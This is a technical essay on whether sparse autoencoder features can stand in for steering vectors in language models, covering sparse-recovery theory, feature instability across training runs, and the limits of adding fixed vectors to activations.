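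Real activations also aren't exact sparse sums. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, point out that finding sparse representations from noisy data is unstable in general, and prove stability only for codes that are sparse enough in dictionaries with favorable structure. One of Mendoza-Smith's ordinary SAEs has a reconstruction error of 0.34 relative to the length of the activation. If an activation lies halfway between two directions with cosine 0.77, either direction alone, at a suitable strength, reconstructs it with about the same error. At this accuracy, reconstruction gives no reason to prefer one feature over the other.

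### When the active features are random

In the worst case, all the active features overlap with some inactive feature in the same direction. With 100 active features of strength 1 in an ideal dictionary, the interference on that inactive feature could reach 1.9, nearly twice the strength of a real signal. If the overlaps have effectively random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical interference is $\sqrt{100}\times0.0193$, or about 0.19.

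Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a formal version of this for a model in which each feature is independently either off or on at strength 1. The decoder takes the overlap of $x$ with every feature direction, subtracts a threshold of roughly one half, and sets negative results to zero. With high probability, it finds exactly the active features if their expected number is below the order of $d/\log m$ and the dictionary has low coherence and is nearly tight, which means that its directions cover the space evenly.

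For Gemma-2-2B, with an ideal dictionary and a permitted failure rate of 1%, the average-case theorem allows an expected 12 active features, fewer than the worst-case figure of 26. The ratio $d/\log m$ is about 237, which looks like enough for many SAEs, but it leaves out the theorem's constants. A normal approximation to the interference suggests that the true limit of this decoder is in the high twenties. The average-case advantage is real for wider models, but at this width, with an ideal dictionary, it is very small.

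Random dictionaries benefit more. Vompa shows that, for any fixed set of active features and a dictionary of random directions, reading each feature from its overlap with $x$ works with high probability when $d$ is of order $k\log m$. With no noise, a permitted error of 0.5 and the same 1% failure rate, the formula gives 19 active features, compared with four under the worst-case coherence guarantee for a random dictionary.

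| Guarantee | Dictionary | Codes it covers | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | ideal, μ = 0.0193 | all | 26 |
| Coherence | random, μ ≈ 0.12 | all | 4 |
| Coherence | any with one pair at cosine 0.5 | all | 1 |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | ideal | 99% of random on-off codes | 12 on average |
| Vompa | random | any fixed set, with 99% probability | 19 |

Vompa's theorem requires the features' directions to be random, though the features themselves needn't be independent. In a trained model, related features may well have related directions. Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions because they occur together. Such features reinforce each other, which may help the model but makes it harder to tell whether one or both are active.

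Shi and colleagues describe a lower bound on the width needed for a single linear map to read every possible combination of $k$ active features to within a fixed error. The width has to grow nearly as fast as $k^2$, even if a designer is free to choose the feature directions and the map separately, so the worst-case problem isn't just an artifact of coherence proofs. Methods that search for a sparse code, like basis pursuit, can avoid this limit.

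### What trained dictionaries look like

There is direct evidence that trained SAEs fall outside the classical guarantees. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, cite an earlier finding that trained dictionaries often contain pairs of directions that are nearly opposite. An SAE whose code has no negative entries needs two directions to represent a concept that can go either way. Such a pair has an absolute cosine close to 1, which leaves a coherence guarantee for one feature at most. (Opposite directions are less harmful than this suggests, because a nonnegative code can still tell which of the two is active.)

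Nelson and colleagues also measured overlaps among directions that the encoder tends to select together. They trained SAEs with 4,096 directions on activations of width 768 from the small language model Pythia-160M, allowing 40 active features per token. Even for an ideal dictionary of that shape, coherence guarantees recovery of at most 15 active features. For each input, they took the 80 features with the largest values before the SAE discards all but 40, and computed how far the eigenvalues of those directions' overlap matrix were from 1. The average squared deviation was 0.183 for a standard SAE and about 0.10 for the same number of random directions of the same width.

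This number rules out applying the classical theorem, which guarantees that basis pursuit recovers 40 active features only if the restricted isometry constant $\delta_{80}$ is below 0.414. The constant is at least as large as the typical eigenvalue deviation on any one set of 80 features, so here it is at least $\sqrt{0.183}\approx0.43$. When Nelson and colleagues added a training penalty on these overlaps, the squared deviation fell to 0.114, which is low enough that it no longer rules the theorem out. Showing that the theorem applies would still require checking the largest deviation over all sets of 80.

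They then tested whether two training runs on the same data find the same codes. After matching up the features of two standard SAEs, they found that the features active in both made up about 0.40 of the union of the two active sets, or roughly 23 shared features out of 40. Allowing negative entries in the code raised the ratio to 0.63, or about 31 out of 40. A weaker theorem in the same paper, which requires the isometry condition only for combinations of features that actually occur, gives some hope for better-behaved dictionaries. With sufficiently varied data and low reconstruction error, two SAEs that meet this condition must have nearly the same directions and codes, up to reordering and changes of sign.

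Mendoza-Smith designed expander SAEs with provable recovery in mind. Each decoder direction has only a few nonzero coordinates, at positions fixed before training. If every small set of directions touches many different coordinates, and no direction puts too much of its weight on a few of them, then the code is provably unique. Mendoza-Smith trained such SAEs on Pythia-70M, which has a width of 512, and found that none of them met the condition. Some of them had too many nonzero entries to meet it. With 64 active features, the theorem requires that in any set of 128 directions, fewer than half of the nonzero entries land on coordinates another entry already uses. At 50 nonzero entries per direction, such a set has 6,400 entries for 512 coordinates, so at least 92% of them land on a coordinate already in use.

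These SAEs still reconstructed activations reasonably well even though the condition failed. But good reconstruction doesn't show that they recovered the right codes, because nobody knows what the right codes are for a real language model.

The theorems also assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove something close to this for networks trained to classify inputs. If the correct label depends on sparse underlying variables through a linear map with spark above $2k$, and the network is wide enough and reaches the best possible loss, then the part of its activations that the classifier uses is a linear function of those variables, and this second map also has spark above $2k$. But if the network has fewer dimensions than the labels depend on, the best representation is generally nonlinear. Checking which case applies to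 a language model would require knowing the underlying variables.

### The limits of a one-step encoder

Even with a good dictionary, an SAE doesn't solve the sparse-recovery problem the way the theorems assume. Its encoder applies one linear map and then thresholds each entry of the result. Orthogonal matching pursuit instead chooses features one at a time, and it computes the residual left by the features already chosen before it chooses the next.

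With the three-direction dictionary, this can matter even when only *one* feature is active. Suppose that feature can have any strength from 1 to 2. The dictionary's coherence is 0.8, so the guarantee covers this case and orthogonal matching pursuit always finds the right feature. The encoder's entry for feature 2 is nonzero only on one side of a line in the plane. To be correct, it must be zero at (0, 0), where no feature is active, at (2, 0), where feature 1 is active at strength 2, and at (0, 2), where feature 3 is active at strength 2. It is then zero everywhere in the triangle with those corners. This triangle contains $d_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$, so any weights and threshold that meet these conditions also make the entry zero when feature 2 is active at strength 1.

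Klindt and colleagues cite a general proof that SAEs with this kind of encoder can't achieve optimal recovery, and evidence that more expressive encoders recover codes better. Vompa's explanation is that adding a simple threshold to a linear readout doesn't extend what it can distinguish. Transformers can in principle decode iteratively, so a model might use features packed too densely for an SAE trained on it to recover.

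We can measure part of the gap by keeping the trained dictionary and replacing only the encoder. Mendoza-Smith replaced it with orthogonal matching pursuit, which reduced the expander SAEs' reconstruction error by 15 to 25%. An ordinary SAE's error fell by a similar proportion, from 0.343 to 0.270. However, orthogonal matching pursuit was about 11,000 times slower on a GPU than the ordinary SAE's encoder.

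Lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a more reliable code. On synthetic data with known features, Nelson and colleagues found that increasing the encoder's refinement steps from one to five raised the overlap between two training runs' active features from 0.487 to 0.997. On Pythia-160M, the same change reduced the reconstruction error but lowered the overlap from 0.526 to 0.375. They suspect that the overlap fell because the larger encoder is difficult to train. Replacing the trained encoders of two standard SAEs with orthogonal matching pursuit also lowered the overlap slightly, which suggests that the dictionaries are part of the problem.

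### Reading a code and writing one

The guarantees so far concern recovering the code $f$ behind an activation $x$. A feature intervention instead changes the activation, and the experimenter chooses which features to change, so no recovery theorem is necessary. The open question is how the rest of the model will respond, which none of these theorems covers.

Sparse-recovery guarantees can't determine which behaviors a dictionary can produce, even in principle, because two dictionaries can have identical guarantees and produce completely different behaviors. If we apply the same rotation of the 2,304-dimensional space to every direction in a dictionary, the overlaps between directions stay the same, and so do the spark, the coherence and the restricted isometry constants. But the model's later layers haven't rotated, so a direction that made the model mention baseball before the rotation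 probably does nothing recognizable after it.

Better reading can even come with a smaller range of possible changes. A dictionary of 2,304 perpendicular directions has a coherence of zero, and every code in it is unique, however many features are active. But a single feature can move the activation along only 2,304 lines, compared with 16,384 for the larger dictionary. Conversely, adding a near-copy of an existing direction ruins the coherence guarantee while leaving every earlier intervention available. (As the covering calculation showed, low coherence doesn't lift the ceiling on how much of a random direction a few features can capture.)

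The theory does help with interpreting an intervention. If a working steering vector has two equally sparse codes, any explanation of its effect that relies on just one of them is arbitrary. A unique sparse code removes that ambiguity, but it doesn't show that the model uses the features in the code. Shi and colleagues stress that a property can be readable from activations even if it plays no part in the model's computation. Testing whether the model uses a feature requires changing that feature and measuring the effect on behavior.

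Low coherence also makes interference predictable. Adding $a\,d_i$ changes the activation's overlap with $d_j$ by exactly $a\langle d_i,d_j\rangle$, which is at most $a\mu$ in size. At a strength of 100, the change is at most 1.9 in an ideal dictionary, but it is 50 for a neighbor with cosine 0.5. Some interference is unavoidable. In a dictionary of this size, a direction's squared overlaps with all the others add up to at least 6.1 on average, by the same argument that gives the Welch bound. A good dictionary spreads this total over thousands of features, so each overlap is small. Even then, the calculation covers only the dictionary's own directions, and a later layer may respond to others.

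Reading features accurately matters more directly for interventions that depend on the input. Clamping, for instance, changes a feature by the difference between the target value and the encoder's estimate. If a feature's true value is 3 but the encoder reads it as 0, clamping it to 4 adds 4 instead of 1, and clamping it to 0 to switch it off changes nothing.

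## Do learned dictionaries contain the directions that behaviors need?

The result of adding a fixed set of features depends on whether the dictionary has a feature, or a short combination of features, close to the direction that a behavior needs. Encoder errors don't affect the result, because this method doesn't use the encoder. Nobody has a list of the directions that behaviors need in a real language model, so the cleanest test uses artificial activations built from features that the experimenters chose.

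### A test with known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) trained four SAE designs on artificial activations, each made by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. It gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

When all the features were equally common, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries in each code, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any decoder direction, although the SAE explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on active features, which makes training less likely to arrive at a different decomposition.

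In real models some features are far more common than others. To imitate this, the team spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Explained variance doesn't reflect the loss because common features contribute most of the variance. Here the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of feature occurrences, so an SAE can miss the other 92% and still reconstruct activations fairly well.

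The setup is demanding, with 20 features active in only 100 dimensions, but TopK's near-perfect result with equally common features shows that the task was solvable at least in that case. TopK again came first on a separate benchmark with correlated features. The missing features are a concern for steering because, if a behavior depends on a concept that is rare in the training text, that concept's direction is among the least likely to be in the dictionary.

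### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features on real activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions in which some part stayed random. If the standard tests measure whether an SAE has found the model's own features, the partly random versions should score much worse.

Causal editing is the test closest to steering. The experimenter encodes the activation for "Paris", replaces some entries of the code with the entries for "Tokyo", and decodes the result. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people in Paris speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160.

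| Decoder directions | Highest possible cosine with a direction perpendicular to the start | Variance explained | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 1 | 85% | 0.72 |
| Within cosine 0.80 of a random start | 0.60 | 79% | 0.73 |
| Within cosine 0.90 | 0.44 | 73% | 0.71 |
| Within cosine 0.95 | 0.31 | 69% | 0.68 |
| Fixed at the random start | 0 | 43% | 0.56 |

A dictionary whose directions had to stay close to random vectors scored 0.73, and the fully trained one scored 0.72. This difference is smaller than the variation between seeds, which was about 0.04. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the directions it uses are special.

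But the tie doesn't show that random directions are just as good. A direction whose cosine with its starting point must stay at or above 0.8 can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that starting point, whereas the best of 73,728 purely random directions would have a cosine of about 0.1 with that feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the constraint almost certainly keeps the dictionary from matching an arbitrary feature closely, but steering doesn't need a close match. When they fixed the directions completely, the score dropped to 0.56.

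The score of 0.56 is less impressive than it looks, because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, with full marks for preserving other facts and none for changing the intended one. Above that baseline, the fully random dictionary gained about a quarter as much as the trained one. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including one SAE that explained none of the variance, so the test barely separated good dictionaries from bad ones. Across all the settings, formal tests favored the fully trained SAE on editing in 20 of 30 comparisons.

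These edits also involve too many features to count as sparse here. With 160 active features per token, the codes for "Paris" and "Tokyo" can differ in around 320 entries, and the experimenter trains a mask to choose which of them to swap. The covering calculation showed that even 100 features from an arbitrary dictionary can capture up to half of a random direction, so a few hundred can do a lot to compensate for poor directions. Three features can't, so I expect the quality of the dictionary to matter much more for an intervention that small.

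Tests of single features don't settle the question either. When only the most predictive feature was used to identify a concept, accuracy was 0.72 for trained SAEs and 0.69 for the best frozen version. Automatic descriptions of features were nearly as accurate for the constrained dictionary as for the trained one (0.88 and 0.90). With tens of thousands of features, some will track any given concept by chance, so a feature with a convincing label may still work poorly for steering.

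### Missing, split and absorbed features

The simplest way a dictionary can lack a direction is to leave it in the reconstruction error. The trained SAE at layer 12 leaves 15% of the variance unexplained. Learning a feature that accounts for little variance barely lowers the training loss, even if later layers respond strongly to that feature.

Rare concepts suffer most from this, and the choice of training text decides which concepts are rare. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. One saw general web text and the other saw chat conversations. The target was a behavior direction, the average activation on requests the model refuses minus the average on requests it answers. It took more than 32 features from the web-text dictionary to approximate this direction better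 than a single feature from the chat dictionary did. Both dictionaries had the same size and came from the same model, so a direction can be one feature away or dozens of features away depending only on what the SAE read. (The comparison used one SAE per dataset, so some of the gap could be luck.)

A larger dictionary can help. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* found that larger SAEs learn some features that have no counterpart in smaller ones. But larger SAEs can also split one general feature into several more specific ones, as Paulo and Belrose (2026) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. If the model's behavior depends on the general concept, the experimenter may need all of the specific features, which is a problem when the intervention can use only a few.

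Absorption is subtler. An SAE may have a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for the word "lion", and the general feature may fail to activate on "lion". Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions $g$ and $h$. Representing "lion" honestly takes two active features. The SAE can save one by giving its "lion" feature the direction $(g+h)/\sqrt2$ and leaving the general feature off. This has awkward consequences for an intervention:

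- Adding the "lion" feature also pushes the model toward words that start with L.
- Clamping the general feature to zero leaves the L direction in place on every "lion" token.
- Getting $h$ alone takes $\sqrt2$ times the "lion" feature *minus* the general feature.

The needed direction is still within reach of two features, but only if the intervention can use a negative strength.

### Different seeds give different dictionaries

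The features a dictionary learns also depend on its random initialization. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched the same feature in the other SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 30% of their features on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, and 42% on the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 each. When they trained nine such Pythia SAEs with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, longer training increased the overlap, and older SAE designs that penalize total activation were more consistent across seeds than TopK.

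Some unmatched features are still interpretable. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well. The cosine between this feature and its assigned counterpart in the other run was only 0.10. Even a matched feature is an imprecise substitute for steering. At a cosine of 0.7, steering with the match pushes activations about as far perpendicular to the original direction as along it.

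Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked whether the directions behind unmatched features are absent from the other dictionaries. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and estimated that features reappear about 75% of the time on average, under a looser criterion that compares only decoder directions. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable ones were rarer and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Removing them from the reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss much less than removing stable features did, even when the team removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower frequency.

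Although individual unstable features didn't recur, the subspace they spanned largely did. This suggests that different runs learn different directions for the same region of activation space. That helps only a little with steering with a missing feature, because the subspace has an effective dimension of around 60% of the model's width. A direction inside it could still need dozens of features from another run's dictionary.

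If no intervention on a few features from one SAE produces a target behavior, the cause may be that particular training run. An SAE trained with a different random seed could contain the missing direction.

### Why encoding a steering vector misleads

Running a working steering vector through an SAE's encoder and reading off the active features fails to show whether a few features could replace the vector. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi showed why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024). They built a vector for corrigibility, meaning a willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of contrasting prompts for the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. They then compared the encoder's output for this vector with its output for a vector of zeros.

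The codes for the steering vector and the zero vector were almost the same. The strongest feature, number 4888, had a value of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zero vector, and four of the top five features were the same. The encoder's bias causes this similarity. Ordinary activations have a large constant component, present whatever the text, that points strongly away from feature 4888. The encoder offsets it with a bias of about 86, so the feature normally stays near zero. A steering vector is a difference between two averages, so the constant component cancels, but the encoder still adds its bias. Making the steering vector longer doesn't help, because no multiple of it contains the component that the subtraction removed.

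The second problem is that the encoder outputs zero for negative projections, which make up about half of the largest projections in these vectors. It can also activate an unrelated feature in their place. For example, feature 14004 was active mainly on the prompts without the target behavior, and its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of feature 3517, which was rarely active on either set of prompts. The encoder gave 3517 a positive activation, although the more natural reading is that the vector contains less of 14004.

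That is wrong as an explanation but less bad as an intervention, since adding feature 3517 does move the activation opposite to feature 14004, though it also moves it somewhat in other directions. But it uses one of the few permitted features on an inferior substitute.

### Signed pursuit, differences of codes and custom dictionaries

One fix is to ignore the encoder and fit the vector directly with decoder directions, using matching pursuit or a similar search that allows negative strengths. This avoids distortion from the encoder bias. If the vector contains −1 unit of feature 14004, a signed search correctly picks that feature because its overlap of −1 is larger in magnitude than the 0.82 overlap with feature 3517. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) uses a related method, orthogonal least squares, to choose signed groups of directions from a 192-feature dictionary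 for small models that select actions. It presents these groups as a test of whether a few directions can make a useful intervention, and explicitly not as evidence that one feature stands for one concept.

Another repair encodes the ordinary activations *before* subtracting. For $n$ pairs of activations with and without the behavior, the steering vector $v$ is the average of $x_j^+-x_j^-$, and its code is the average difference of codes:

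$$\Delta f=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[f(x_j^+)-f(x_j^-)\big],\qquad v-W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta f=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[e_j^+-e_j^-\big].$$

The encoder now receives only the kind of input it was trained on, and $\Delta f$ can have negative entries. In the second equation, reconstruction errors that are the same in both sets cancel, but any part of the behavior that the SAE misses altogether stays in the remainder. Kissane and colleagues used this method to rank features by the size of their average difference, kept the top $k$, and refitted the strengths by least squares.

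Neither repair can supply a direction that the dictionary lacks. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a dictionary on steering vectors. It paired each activation from a target dataset with its nearest neighbor from a contrasting dataset, then trained a very small SAE, with 16 features and about four active at a time, on the differences. The SAE has no decoder bias, so every reconstruction is just a sum of feature directions. For medical text, the learned directions included cell signaling, treatment procedures and references to research studies, which the ordinary difference vector mixes together.

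Hiramatsu and colleagues measured how consistently a vector steers by applying it to 128 instructions, having a language model name the most prominent new concept in each reply, and computing how similar those names were. On average, the small dictionary's features steered more consistently than the ordinary difference vector in seven of eight settings, typically with similarities of 0.3 to 0.55 against 0.14 to 0.24. However, these figures cover only the two to seven features that passed a filter for relevance and clear effects, and applying the same filter to randomly chosen difference vectors reproduced part of the improvement. The team calls the result an existence proof, which seems right.

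They also found that removing a single unwanted component from a steering vector strengthened its intended effect, clearly so at the earlier of the two layers tested in each model. So a steering vector can have a weak effect because it contains both the needed direction and one that works against it.

If we may train a custom dictionary on the behavior we want, we could include the working steering vector as a feature, and one feature would always be enough. Being able to produce a behavior with a few features is therefore informative about a model only if the dictionary was fixed before anyone chose the behavior.

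### How many features keep a steering vector's effect?

The most direct measurement comes from LLaVA-Next, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes both images and text. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors for this model from the difference between two classes of picture. Adding such a vector at the image positions makes the model describe something that isn't there. When steered toward pizza, it described a picture of hay bales on a farm as a picnic.

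They then approximated these vectors with signed combinations of features from an SAE with about 32,000 features, trained on pictures and captions, and optimized the strengths to get a close match with few features. Fewer than 100 features approximated the vectors well, while random vectors needed far more. Approximations with only 20 features steered about as well as the originals, according to a language model that graded the replies for both steering and coherence. For a typical random direction, 20 features from any dictionary of this size could capture at most about 10%. These steering vectors are therefore compressible in the sense defined earlier, and preserving their effect took fewer features than closely approximating the vectors themselves.

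The evidence for text is more limited. In the small Qwen model, removing the direction of the best chat-trained feature from all activations changed the model's refusals slightly more than removing the full behavior direction did, so one feature was enough in that model. But Kissane and colleagues also cite work on another small model, Phi-3 Mini, where a combination of features was needed to compete with the corresponding direction. In earlier attempts to reconstruct vectors for tasks such as English-to-Spanish translation, the reconstructed vectors lost much of the original effect, although those attempts used the encoder in the way Mayne and colleagues later showed to be misleading.

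Nobody seems to have tested text-only models by taking many working steering vectors, approximating each with 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 features from a general-purpose dictionary, and publishing how much of the effect remains. The picture classes in LLaVA-Next are a favorable case because they are common, concrete and well represented in the SAE's training data. The count of 20 features for those classes is therefore weak evidence of how many features would preserve a vector for a behavior that is rare or depends on reasoning.

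## What can adding a fixed vector do in principle?

Twenty features steered LLaVA-Next about as well as the original vectors, although they did not closely reproduce those vectors. This is possible because an added vector affects the output only through the later layers, which may respond the same way to quite different vectors. The possible effects of a fixed vector therefore depend on how the later layers turn changes in activations into changes in outputs.

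### From activations to outputs

At the end of its computation, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. Let $F_x(h)$ be the logits that the later layers compute from an activation $h$ on prompt $x$. For a small strength $a$,

$$F_x(h+a\,v)\ \approx\ F_x(h)+a\,J(x)\,v.$$

$J(x)$ is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entries are the rates at which each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. In Gemma-2-2B it has 2,304 columns and about 256,000 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary. If we add the vector at several token positions, each position contributes its own term of this form.

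If the Jacobian didn't depend on the prompt, steering would add the same numbers to the logits on every prompt. That could make a model mention baseball, but it couldn't make a model swap two answers. Suppose a model copies its input. On input *a*, the logit for *a* is 2 higher than the logit for *b*, and on input *b* it is 2 lower. A fixed shift adds the same amount $c$ to the difference between the two logits on both inputs. Swapping the answers would require $2+c<0$ and $-2+c>0$, and no $c$ satisfies both.

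At the final layer this limit is exact, apart from any normalization, because the logits are a linear function of the last activation. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) avoids the limit by using a fitted matrix to compute the added vector from the current activation. On Llama-3.1-8B, this method averaged 75.5% on eight classification benchmarks, against 70.8% for the best earlier method and 63.5% with no intervention. The earlier methods intervene elsewhere in the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of making the vector depend on the input. But a fixed vector at the final layer could only have favored the same labels on every question.

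The Jacobian does vary at earlier layers. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, sampled 50 Jacobians for each layer of Gemma-2-2B and measured the similarity of their dominant directions on a scale from 0 to 1. On unrelated prompts, the similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle layers. Even on prompts about a single concept, it was only around 0.5 in the middle layers. Each of these Jacobians covers one layer, and $J(x)$ is a product of many, so the differences could compound.

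Skifstad and colleagues found that the layers behave similarly enough across prompts to reuse one set of Jacobians for all prompts in a steering method that works well. The method adjusts its strength to the current activation, so it doesn't add a fixed vector. The remaining variation across prompts allows a fixed vector to have different effects on different prompts. Their error bound for the linear approximation grows with the square of the change in activations, so doubling the change can quadruple the error, and this account may not apply at all to steering at high strength.

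### Why different vectors act alike

If the Jacobian of the logits, $J(x)$, satisfies $J(x)\,v_0=0$ for some nonzero $v_0$, then adding $v$ and adding $v+v_0$ have the same effect on the logits, to first order. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses this to prove that infinitely many vectors are equivalent to any given steering vector whenever such a $v_0$ exists. However, it may not exist, because the Jacobian has many more rows than columns. The equivalence holds on every prompt only if the same $v_0$ satisfies the equation for every prompt's Jacobian.

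Venkatesh and Kurapath have only indirect evidence that the later layers don't respond to most directions. They recorded activations on 200 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, and found substantial variation along only 57 to 63 directions. But the directions along which activations vary may not be the ones the later layers respond to, and they acknowledge that they did not verify that the two sets match. Also, if each prompt contributes one activation, 200 prompts can't show variation along more than 199 directions.

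Vectors can also be equivalent in a weaker sense that doesn't require $v_0$ to exist. A behavioral target depends on an average score, and to first order an added vector $v$ changes that score by $g\cdot v$, where $g$ is the score's gradient. All vectors with the same overlap with $g$ therefore have the same effect on the score, however much they differ in the 2,303 dimensions perpendicular to $g$. Up to 100 mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.1 with $g$, and a vector along any of them would raise the score as much as a vector one-tenth as long along $g$.

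In the main experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath built steering vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They added a random perpendicular vector to each and compared the trait scores from the original and altered vectors on 100 new prompts. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, which is negligible by the usual convention. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a conference abstract of the same work, reports that the altered vectors kept 95 to 100% of the original effect.

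This supports the weaker equivalence but provides little evidence for or against the stronger one. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with $g$, so adding one should barely change the score even if the later layers respond to it strongly.

The later layers do seem to respond to the perpendicular vector. When it was as long as the steering vector, adding it changed the next-token logits by 54 to 105% as much as the steering vector had. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that *replacing* the steering vector with a random one changed the logits even more. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length moves the activation $\sqrt2$ times as far as adding the perpendicular one. If the later layers responded equally to all directions, adding would therefore change the logits $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ times as much as replacing,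 and the five ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and 0.73. So the altered vectors gave similar trait scores but changed the outputs in other ways.

One pair of vectors from two different extraction methods gave similar sentiment scores in Llama, even though their cosine similarity was −0.54. Under the linear account, such vectors should usually have opposite effects. The scores may be similar because neither vector changed sentiment much.

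### A target is a region of vectors

All the vectors that bring the score to θ at a cost of no more than κ form a region of activation space, and a sum of $k$ features reaches the behavioral target if it lands anywhere in that region. The covering calculation was therefore stricter than necessary, because it measured how closely features can copy one particular vector.

To first order, the condition on the score is $g\cdot v\ge c$ for some constant $c$, so the vectors that satisfy it are those on one side of a hyperplane. With no limit on strength or damage, almost any single feature would satisfy it with the right sign and enough strength. If $g$ is unrelated to the dictionary, the covering ceilings imply that a vector built from one feature must be at least ten times as long as the shortest vector of any kind that works. The minimum ratio falls to 3.4 with ten features and 1.4 with a hundred.

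Whether the target is reachable then depends on how much damage the extra length does. Suppose the later layers responded to only 60 dimensions of the activation, about as many as Llama's activations varied in. A few features would then need to match the target only in those dimensions. Repeating the covering calculation with a width of 60 raises the ceiling from 0.7% to about 24% for one feature, and from 8.1% to about 97% for ten. If instead the later layers respond to every direction, all of the extra length changes the outputs and may use up the permitted damage. The logit measurements are closer to this second case, although a change in logits isn't always damage, since it may only replace one suitable word with another.

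The region can also be empty. Each prompt imposes its own condition on $v$, and in the swapping example the two conditions contradict each other.

### One vector as one example

Language models can learn a task from examples in a prompt such as "a → A, b → B, c →". This is called in-context learning. A task vector is the activation at the last arrow of such a prompt. Injecting it at the arrow of a new prompt without examples often makes the model perform the task. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that an injected task vector acts like a single example that blends the original ones.

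They use this to derive a limit for transformers with linear attention, a simplified form that is easier to analyze. After seeing examples $(x_i,y_i)$, one layer of such a model can predict the answer to a query $x$ as $Wx$, where $W$ is proportional to $\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$. Each example contributes a rank-one matrix, so if a task vector acts as one example, $W$ has rank one and its outputs all lie along a single line.

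Now suppose the task is to map *a* to *b* and *b* to *a*, with $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(0,1)$. With both examples in the prompt, the model gets

$$W=b\,a^\top+a\,b^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which swaps the two correctly. Blending the examples into one gives an input of $a+b$ and an output of $a+b$, up to scale, so

$$W=(a+b)(a+b)^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix sends both inputs to $(1,1)$, which favors neither answer. No other rank-one matrix does better. If a rank-one matrix $W$ maps $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $x$, both vectors must lie on its single output line, so $x=cy$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ to both sides gives $y=cx=c^2y$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore only swap a vector with itself or its negative.

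Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-7B with tasks that combine a mapping and its inverse, such as switching each letter to the opposite case. Each task used ten examples, either in the prompt or condensed into a task vector.

| Task | One direction, task vector | Reverse, task vector | Both directions, examples in prompt | Both directions, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 91% | 99% | 100% | 55% |
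| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 76% | 51% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 54% | 35% |
| Antonyms | 83% | – | 83% | 73% |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 100% | 98% |

The letter task gives the clearest result. The task vector worked in each direction separately, but on the combined task the model gave the right letter and guessed the case. The translation result is harder to interpret because the model also did poorly when the prompt included examples. Copying and antonyms are the two exceptions the theory allows, if antonyms have roughly opposite vectors.

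The theory also predicts that injecting several vectors will help. Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama-13B by replacing the activation at every arrow in prompts with one to four examples. Accuracy on the combined tasks was 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points higher than with a single injected vector, a small improvement if rank is the main obstacle.

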